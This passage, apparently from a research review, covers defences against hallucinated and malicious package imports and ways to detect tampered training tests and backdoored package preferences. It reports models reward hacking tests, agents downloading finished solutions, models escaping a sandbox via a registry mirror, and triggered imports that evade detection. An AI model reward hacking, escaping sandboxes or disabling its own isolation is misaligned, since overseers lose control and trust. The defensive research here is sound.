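HumanEval scores did not change, but this was a weak test of side effects. HumanEval tasks require short functions that rarely need an install command, so the program probably did almost nothing.

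A rate of zero also doesn't mean the models chose the right packages. A model that would have invented a name may instead write a real but unsuitable one, and the paper does not measure how often this happens. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with the restriction and 1,004 without it, and nobody checked whether the extra ones were useful.

The tests covered only `pip install` commands in chat, not dependency files or coding agents. The program also does not restrict import lines. Only someone who runs the model can add such a restriction, because doing so requires direct control over the token probabilities.

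### Editing a small part of the model

Model editing changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe BOUND, a model-editing method they tested on three open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

BOUND starts with 50 prompts that often make the model invent package names. The model answers each prompt five times, and a program sorts the names in the answers into real and invented ones. BOUND then measures how strongly the model favours the first tokens of the invented names over those of the real ones, and calculates which weight matrices most influence that preference. It attaches small trainable additions to the five most influential matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented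 ones less likely, while a penalty discourages other changes.

The table shows the average share of invented names for the three models. The rates are high because the researchers chose prompts on which more than half of the answers had contained an invented name.

| Task | Before editing | After editing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, same prompts | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
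| Recommending packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

The edit helped most with recommending packages, the task it was trained on. It had much less effect on writing code, which is what users usually ask for. Finding the matrices and training the additions took less than two minutes on average and produced a 731 KB file, compared with about 14 GB for a fully fine-tuned model. Most HumanEval scores changed by less than two percentage points.

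Liu and colleagues also show that a low rate of invented names can be misleading. When they fine-tuned all of Llama 3.1 on the same 50 prompts, it invented no names in install commands, but only because it had stopped naming packages altogether. BOUND avoids this by reinforcing real names. Without this reinforcement, the share of answers that named at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%.

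BOUND counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, so an attacker can't turn an invented name into a correct answer by registering it later. But BOUND also counts genuine packages first released after the cutoff as errors when the model names them.

### Why looking up the name is not enough

Checking that a suggested package exists before installing it, as developers are often advised to do, does not catch a malicious package once an attacker has registered the name. An attacker can also write convincing documentation and set up a GitHub repository, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, so even a developer who reads about the project may be fooled.

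A real package can also be the wrong one. In the blog post *Slopsquatting*, Tim Schipper (2026) gives the example of `tabula`, which a model might suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

Existence checks also raise false alarms. Schipper collected the 34 different package names that coding agents had proposed installing on one computer in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was Schipper's own unpublished tool. An early version of Schipper's script had mistaken three ordinary English words for package names, and all three were registered. The sample is too small to give an error rate, but it shows how crowded the registries are.

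### Checking who published the package

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, describe a program that takes package names from code a model has written and looks them up on PyPI. If a package exists, a classifier judges it by ten features, including how closely its name resembles popular ones, how many maintainers it has and whether it links to GitHub. If the program flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature. After two failed attempts, a larger model takes over.

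Raj and Sahu wrote 300 prompts, about 105 of them meant to provoke wrong package names. Llama 3.1 8B produced code with no flagged names on its first attempt for 186 prompts. A second attempt fixed another 28, and Llama 3.3 70B fixed 14 more, so 228 prompts (76%) ended with no flagged names. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 prompts it received, often because it invented the same names. A model from another company might do better, but Raj and Sahu did not test one.

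The program raised 179 flags across all attempts, 90 of them for names already registered on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would miss half of the wrong names. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because many of the flagged names were probably correct. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, and `PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow, a popular image package. The program converts import names to install names only when PyPI has no package under the import name. PyPI has an old package called `pil`, so the program flags a correct `import PIL`.

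The same problem could affect `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also correct import names for well-known packages. Together with `pil`, they account for 54 of the 90 flags. Some of these flags may be real mistakes that came from wrong install commands. The researchers did not check every registered package to see whether it was a squat or a small, genuine project.

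The program treats import names cautiously because, if it always converted `pil` to Pillow, it could approve an install command that would fetch a different package. A better detector would handle import lines and install commands separately.

The number of maintainers and the GitHub link provide 82% of the classifier's signal. In a separate test, a simple rule that flagged packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did as well as the classifier. But attackers can add links to their packages, and Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against faked details. The classifier can also flag genuine new projects.

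The paper also reports that the share of prompts on which the first model ran out of attempts fell from 79% to 28.7%. Raj and Sahu credit two changes to the program. It first stopped mistaking ordinary words and abbreviations such as `np` for packages, which brought the share down to 57%, and then began converting import names to install names. The figures don't measure how much the classifier helped, because of these changes and because they come from different numbers of prompts.

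### A probability instead of a warning

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) gives each suspicious name a probability of being a problem. A name missing from PyPI normally gets 0.98. A registered package can also get a score if its details look unusual. For example, a package that first appeared within the past 180 days and lists no author gets 0.30.

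That 0.30 is the researchers' own estimate, and a team can update it as it reviews packages:

probability = (3 + packages confirmed as problems) ÷ (10 + packages reviewed)

If the first ten packages reviewed under this rule were all harmless, the probability would fall to 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 Python programs written by six models. With only the PyPI lookup, 95.6% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 88.1% of the programs that imported a missing package. Adding the checks on package details lowered the share of correct alarms to 91.5% and left the share of programs caught unchanged. The drop came from ten extra alarms about two recently registered packages that the prompts had named.

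Those ten alarms counted as false because the researchers treated only packages missing from PyPI as problems. The error rates therefore don't measure how well the detector finds registered malware. Under the same definition, simply checking whether a package exists on PyPI would score 100% on both measures. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either of the two packages is malicious.

A team that blocks only names with a probability above 0.5 would let both packages through. The researchers suggest using two thresholds, for example blocking names above 0.9 and having a person review those between 0.2 and 0.9. This gives registered packages some scrutiny without blocking every new project.

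Alarms might be rare in routine work. None of the 1,134 programs written for ordinary benchmark tasks imported a missing package, once the researchers allowed for import names such as `cv2` that differ from the package name. The higher rates in other studies could still be correct, because benchmark tasks often use well-known libraries, and models probably invent fewer names for these tasks than for requests that call for something obscure.

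### Approved lists and lockfiles

With an approved list, the installer refuses any package that the organisation hasn't accepted. A company can enforce this with an internal registry that holds only approved packages, provided developers' machines cannot also install from the public registry. Installing a package with an invented name then fails, even if an attacker has registered that name. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list more effective than a list of every existing package, but note that somebody has to keep checking and updating it.

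A company could also use its approved list in *PackMonitor* instead of the full PyPI list. The model would then suggest approved packages, and the installer would still catch any unapproved name that got through another way.

A lockfile can give a single project similar protection. If the build machines install only packages whose versions and hashes match the lockfile, a new import can't bring in a package until somebody changes the file. That change is a good time to check who publishes the package, and Spracklen and colleagues recommend that a person verify every new one. If a coding agent can change the lockfile without review, it can add a malicious package and its hash, and the build machines will install it.

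### Waiting periods and isolated installs

Some installers can ignore recent releases. The Python installer uv can exclude files uploaded after a chosen date, and pnpm can refuse releases younger than a set age. A one-day wait would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM release, which was available for less than three hours.

The wait applies to each version separately, so it can also help when an attacker publishes a harmless package and adds malware later. The installer keeps installing the harmless version until the malicious one is old enough. By then, somebody may have found the malware and the registry may have removed it. But if nobody examines the package, waiting only delays the attack. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so teams need a way to make exceptions.

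Isolation limits the damage when a malicious package gets through. A developer can have an agent install and run code in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords, publishing tokens or private files and can contact only the websites it needs. Malware may still run there, but it has little to steal and few places to send data.

The isolation has to continue after installation, because malware can start when a program imports the package. If the developer tests a project in isolation and then runs it on an ordinary laptop, the malicious package gets access to everything the isolation had kept from it.

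### Blocking names at the registry

Registries can protect people who have taken no precautions. PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody may register. It also ignores capitalization in names and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as interchangeable, so `pip install scikit_learn` fetches the real scikit-learn.

A registry has to know which names to block, and PyPI's rules left many of the names on Churilov's early list open to registration. Blocking the most common invented names would be worthwhile, since a small group of them accounts for a large share of the invented-name mentions in Churilov's data. The remaining mentions are spread over more than 2,000 other names, many of which an honest developer might want.

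Npm's placeholders for discovered malware also keep other attackers from taking the packages' names. If a registry removes a malicious package without reserving its name, another attacker may be able to register that name.

Removal comes too late for people who have already installed the package. They have to delete it and replace any passwords or tokens it could have read. A company that keeps its own copies of packages also has to remove the malicious version from its internal registry, or its developers will keep installing it.

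### If the model has learned to prefer a malicious package

A model trained to prefer a malicious package would recommend a name that exists, so an existence check would approve it. No published test covers this situation, so the last column below is inference.

| Defence | Unregistered invented name | Registered lookalike | Malicious package the model has learned to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval or self-checking | Sometimes stops it | Sometimes stops it | Probably fails |
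| Fine-tuning or model editing | Often stops it | Works if the training data mark the name as wrong | Works only if developers know which name to suppress |
| *PackMonitor* with all PyPI names | Stops it in install commands | Fails | Fails |
| Existence check | Stops it | Fails | Fails |
| Check on package details | Stops it, if combined with an existence check | May flag it | May flag it if it still looks new or unusual |
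| Approved list or reviewed lockfile | Stops it | Stops it unless a reviewer accepts it | Stops it unless a reviewer accepts it |
| Waiting period | Nothing to install yet | Works if somebody finds the malware in time | Works if somebody finds the malware in time |
| Isolated install and use | Nothing to install yet | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Prohibited name | Prevents registration | Too late unless the registry also removes the package | Too late unless the registry also removes the package |
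| Malware removal | Nothing to remove yet | Stops new installs after discovery | Stops new installs after discovery |

Lists of approved packages, reviewed lockfiles and isolation still work because they don't depend on the model's judgement, but they have to be outside the model's control. A coding agent that can approve packages or turn off its own isolation could undo the protection while trying to finish a task.

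A trained preference could also make reviewers more likely to accept the package. If a company's developers all used the same model, several of them might request the same unfamiliar package, and a reviewer could mistake these requests for independent evidence that the package was useful. Download counts could mislead in the same way, because a widely used model could make its preferred package popular enough to appear on a list of the most downloaded packages.

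Reviewers would therefore need to examine the publisher and the code, and ask whether an established package could do the job. They might still miss an attack if the package became malicious only after the review. Approving a specific version and hash would help, because any later version would need a new review.

If someone discovered the malware, a registry could protect users much faster than the model's developer could retrain and replace the model. The registry would have to keep the name reserved afterwards, because copies of the old model could keep recommending it for years.

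## Checking tests, environments and trained models

It is best to find a tampered test before anyone trains a model on it, because retraining to remove a habit takes time and may not work. A team can also watch which packages the model uses during training, and later compare the trained model with the original. Researchers designed most published checks to catch honest mistakes or models that cheat, and no published study has tried any of them on tests that reward an import.

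### Running solutions that avoid the package

To find tests that require or favour a particular package, a team can collect several correct solutions to each task, written with different libraries or none, and run the tests on all of them. For the line-fitting task, one solution might use no library, another NumPy, and a third scikit-learn. All three return the right slope, so all should earn full reward. If they all fail, or all earn 0.9 while the supplier's own solution earns 1, the team should read the tests.

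The solutions must come from someone other than the supplier, because the supplier's own solution may import the package and would make the task look sound. Models from several companies could write them without seeing the tests. The team would also need its own tests to distinguish correct solutions that the supplied tests wrongly reject from incorrect ones. If a solution works in the team's own image but crashes in the supplied one, the supplied image may be what favours the package.

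Tests that nobody has tampered with sometimes fail this check too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to add but the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail with an import error.

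### Having models read the tests

Language models can look for such requirements without running any code. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. This method caught 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human reviews had found too strict (89%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound ones (4%). The most serious rating covers tests that require a new name the description never mentions, which would include the name of an unexplained package.

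An attacker could avoid this rating by mentioning the package in the task description. The two models caught 97% of the strict tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose descriptions name more of what the tests check.

Tampered tests would also be hard to find among tests with accidental faults. The models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. At the lower rate, they would flag about 2,300 of 10,000 tasks, even if only ten required an attacker's package. A team could narrow the list to flagged tests that depend on a package, but nobody has measured how well that would work.

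Some training sets already go through a similar filter. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), the developers of SWE-rebench trained a classifier to predict whether tests check the intended fix without relying too much on implementation details.

Adding tests can introduce the same fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that used the official fixes to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers found new tests that depended on details of those fixes in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests. If a supplied solution imported an attacker's package, tests written from that solution could require the import without anyone intending it.

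### Finding out what is in the image

A team can look for unnecessary packages by comparing the packages a project declares with those in its image. The two lists rarely match, even in legitimate projects. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reports that 13% of projects written by coding agents failed to declare one to three packages, and that a Python project declaring three packages typically loaded 37. In the follow-up study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), JavaScript projects installed an average of 11.4 times as many packages as they declared.

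Most of the undeclared packages in the image are indirect dependencies, so the team should compare the image with a list that includes them. It can make this list by installing the declared packages in a clean image, letting the installer add their dependencies, and recording the result. Any package in the supplied image that isn't on the list needs an explanation. This proposed check is untested, and an attacker could get around it by declaring the malicious package or making it a dependency of something the task needs.

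The team should also record who wrote each test, who built each image, and which open-source change the task came from. It can then compare the supplied tests with the original project's tests, which would expose a change made by a vendor but not one that an attacker had already got accepted into the project. If the team finds a tampered task, it can use the record to find other tasks from the same source.

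After the review, the team can store the tests and image with their hashes and check the hashes before each run. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a training set fixed by a similar list of hashes. Its developers first ran every environment and found 6.9% invalid, mostly because they failed checks of their own starting state. During training, they added the tests to the sandbox only after the agent had finished.

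A company can also stop changes while it reviews its environments. Anthropic did this for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as broken tasks and reward hacking, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The article doesn't mention malicious tampering. Freezing and hashing also preserve any problems the review missed.

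### Cutting off the live registry

A frozen collection of packages stops an attacker from changing what succeeds during training by registering a name.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes strict rules for tasks in which a model had to build software from scratch. Rust programs could use only local code or dependencies with known fingerprints, and each build ran offline with a fixed set of tools. The rules were meant to stop the model from passing off existing software as its own. They would also deny any reward to a program that used an unlisted package.

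For tasks that needed downloads, Zarov and colleagues allowed access to chosen registries, including PyPI and npm, and blocked the rest of the internet. They sometimes also had to block the task's own project on a registry, because agents could download the finished code from there. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar compromise that blocks leaked solutions but keeps access to legitimate dependencies. These rules protect against known ways of cheating, but they could still let through a package registered the day before.

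OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier model training after a series of incidents, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation. They were meant to contain the models, but an offline sandbox also can't install a newly registered package unless it can reach a local copy of the registry that fetches new packages on request. Models can escape through such a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that companies use to store copies of packages.

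### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing means giving a program many unusual inputs to find where it fails. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used it to look for accidental faults in verifiers. Ray wrote deliberately flawed verifiers for arithmetic, software commands and short Python functions, paired each with a stricter version, and ran both on generated answers. The flawed code verifier accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, and the strict one accepted none. In a step-by-step comparison, removing credit for printed output lowered the acceptance rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero.

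This method would probably miss a verifier that requires an attacker's package. Every program in the main code experiment was wrong, so such a verifier would have looked excellent because it rejected them all. A smaller experiment included four correct programs among 20, but the fuzzer would need many more, using different packages, to detect the requirement. Ray notes that stricter verifiers can reject more valid answers, and did not train a language model with either version.

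### Separating and hardening the tests

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against models that cheat. The system moves the tests into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce, so the agent can't replace the tests or the software that runs them. One model then reads the tests and looks for ways to pass without doing the task, and another repairs each weakness the first one finds. The system keeps a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, known good solutions still pass, and a model that has seen neither the tests nor the supplied solution can still solve the task.

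The researchers tried this on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a command-line benchmark. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt, although a weaker model made the repairs.

| | Original tests | After separation | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating without seeing the tests | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating after reading the tests | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

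The repairs cost about $1.45 per task. They made cheating harder and did little harm to honest attempts, but a model that could read the tests still cheated successfully more than half the time.

The method assumes that the supplied tests are mostly right, so it could protect a tampered one. Moving the tests to the new sandbox would move a required import with them. The reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken important checks, and it might treat the import as such a check. The system checks that each task is solvable before it starts, but the model doing that check can see the supplied solution and could copy its import.

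The later attempt without the solution is more useful for detecting tampering. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but failed a new one because it had left out a file that the new solution needed. A required import would make new solutions fail in a similar way. But the system would then reject the repair and keep the tampered tests, and it makes this attempt only after finding a way to cheat. A team looking for tampering could make this attempt on every task beforehand and investigate any task that models solve only when they can see the supplied solution, though this use is untested.

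### Planting answers to test the reward

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, consider a malicious or careless supplier of training tasks and rewards. Some companies train models on tasks and rewards that their customers provide, and a customer could reward harmful answers. The company may receive only scores from the customer's computers, without access to the code that produces them.

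With Bait, the company secretly replaces some of the model's responses with openly harmful ones, by default 6 out of 24. It then calculates:

reward divergence = average reward of planted responses − average reward of the model's responses

If the result is zero or more, the company treats the reward as harmful and reverses its sign, so that training discourages the answers the customer wanted.

In the main experiment, about a fifth of the training tasks rewarded harmful answers. A small model's harmfulness score rose from 6.75 to 28.6 without the defence but only to 6.8 with it, and the model still learned its ordinary task. Bait missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups. Early in training it wrongly flagged up to 75% of the harmless groups, mostly because every response in the group had earned zero. These errors did little damage because reversing rewards that are all zero changes nothing.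 The defence made training take 3.8% longer and use 46.7% more GPU memory.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and gave zero reward to the responses that would normally have earned the most. Bait then missed about 30% of harmful groups, but the model did not become more harmful. The attacker had also given zero reward to some of the model's own harmful responses, which weakened the attack.

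Bait would not reveal a required import, because the planted answers are openly harmful, whereas a program with one unfamiliar package looks ordinary. The company could instead plant pairs of correct programs that differ only in whether they use a suspected package. Both programs should earn the same reward. A reward gap of 1 would suggest that the tests require the package, and a gap of 0.1 would suggest that they favour it. Nobody has tested this version, and the company would need to know which package to suspect.

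### Logging packages during training

A log of the model's attempts could supply the names to test. For each attempt, a program would record every package named in an import line, install command or dependency file, and every package the sandbox loaded. It would keep the log outside the sandbox, where the model couldn't change it. The team would look for names the original model had not used on the same tasks, then compare the rewards of attempts with and without each name.

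The comparison has to be made within each task. Suppose a harmless package makes no difference to whether an attempt passes, but the model uses it mainly on an easy task:

| | Attempts with the package | Share that passed | Attempts without it | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 100 | 90% | 900 | 90% |
| Hard task | 10 | 10% | 990 | 10% |
| Both together | 110 | 83% | 1,890 | 48% |

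The combined figures make the package look very valuable, but the figures for each task show that it has no effect.

A real difference within a task isn't proof of tampering either, because good packages also help programs pass. The team could rewrite a few successful programs without the package, then run both its own tests and the supplied tests on them. If the rewritten programs are correct but the supplied tests fail them, the reward depends on the package itself. As with the log, nobody has tested this check for this attack.

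Zarov and colleagues made a similar comparison for another kind of cheating. They audited the model's attempts every one to three days during training and eventually merged 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. In one audit, 24 of 66 attempts had fetched the project's code or the finished change from GitHub, and these earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The two groups may have worked on different tasks, but the gap was large enough to investigate. The audits searched for suspicious downloads and commands, but the published checks do not include a log of new package names.

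For imports, an audit every few days might be too slow. By the earlier rough estimate, 22 useful updates could raise an import from 1% of attempts to more than half, so an automatic alert after each update would be safer. If the team confirms an attack, it can remove the affected tasks and return to a copy of the model saved before the first rewarded import, since further training on clean tasks might not stop the model from importing the package.

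### Comparing package choices before and after

After training, the team can give the original and trained models the same programming requests, none from the training set, and count how often each model uses each package. Both models should have the same settings and tools, and the requests shouldn't mention the suspect packages. This is also a proposal, although it needs only ordinary sampling and counting.

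Suppose the team collects one answer from each model for 2,500 requests. If training had not changed how often the models used a package, each answer containing it would be equally likely to have come from either model. The chance that all of k such answers came from the same model would then be:

2 × (1/2)^k

If k is 10, this is about 0.2%, which would be convincing if the team had checked only one package. But the two models might name 2,000 packages between them, and some would differ by chance. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 2,000 gives 0.0025%. To meet that threshold, a package that the original model never used would have to appear in at least 17 of the trained model's answers.

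If the trained model imported an attacker's package in 1% of its answers, the team would expect to see it 25 times, and the count would reach 17 in about 96% of such comparisons. Now suppose the import has a trigger, and the model writes it in 90% of answers to requests that mention a particular framework, but only one request in 10,000 mentions it:

| | Import in 1% of all answers | Import only after the trigger |
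|---|---|---|
| Expected imports in 2,500 answers | 25 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one import | Almost 100% | 20% |
| Chance of at least 17 imports | 96% | Almost zero |
| Expected imports in a million answers | 10,000 | 90 |

The comparison would almost certainly miss the triggered import, although a widely used model would still write it for many people.

The team could search for likely triggers by writing 50 requests for each of 500 popular frameworks, which would require 25,000 answers from each model. If one of those frameworks were the trigger, about 45 of its 50 answers would contain the import. The team could also add unusual phrases from each supplier's tasks to ordinary requests. Neither approach would probably find a secret phrase the team had no reason to try.

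Training on untampered tasks also changes which packages a model chooses, so a large difference is only a reason to investigate the package and its publisher. To test whether a particular supplier's tasks caused the change, the team could train two copies of a small model, one with those tasks and one without, and repeat the comparison. This would take less compute than retraining the full model, but the small model's package choices might not change in the same way.
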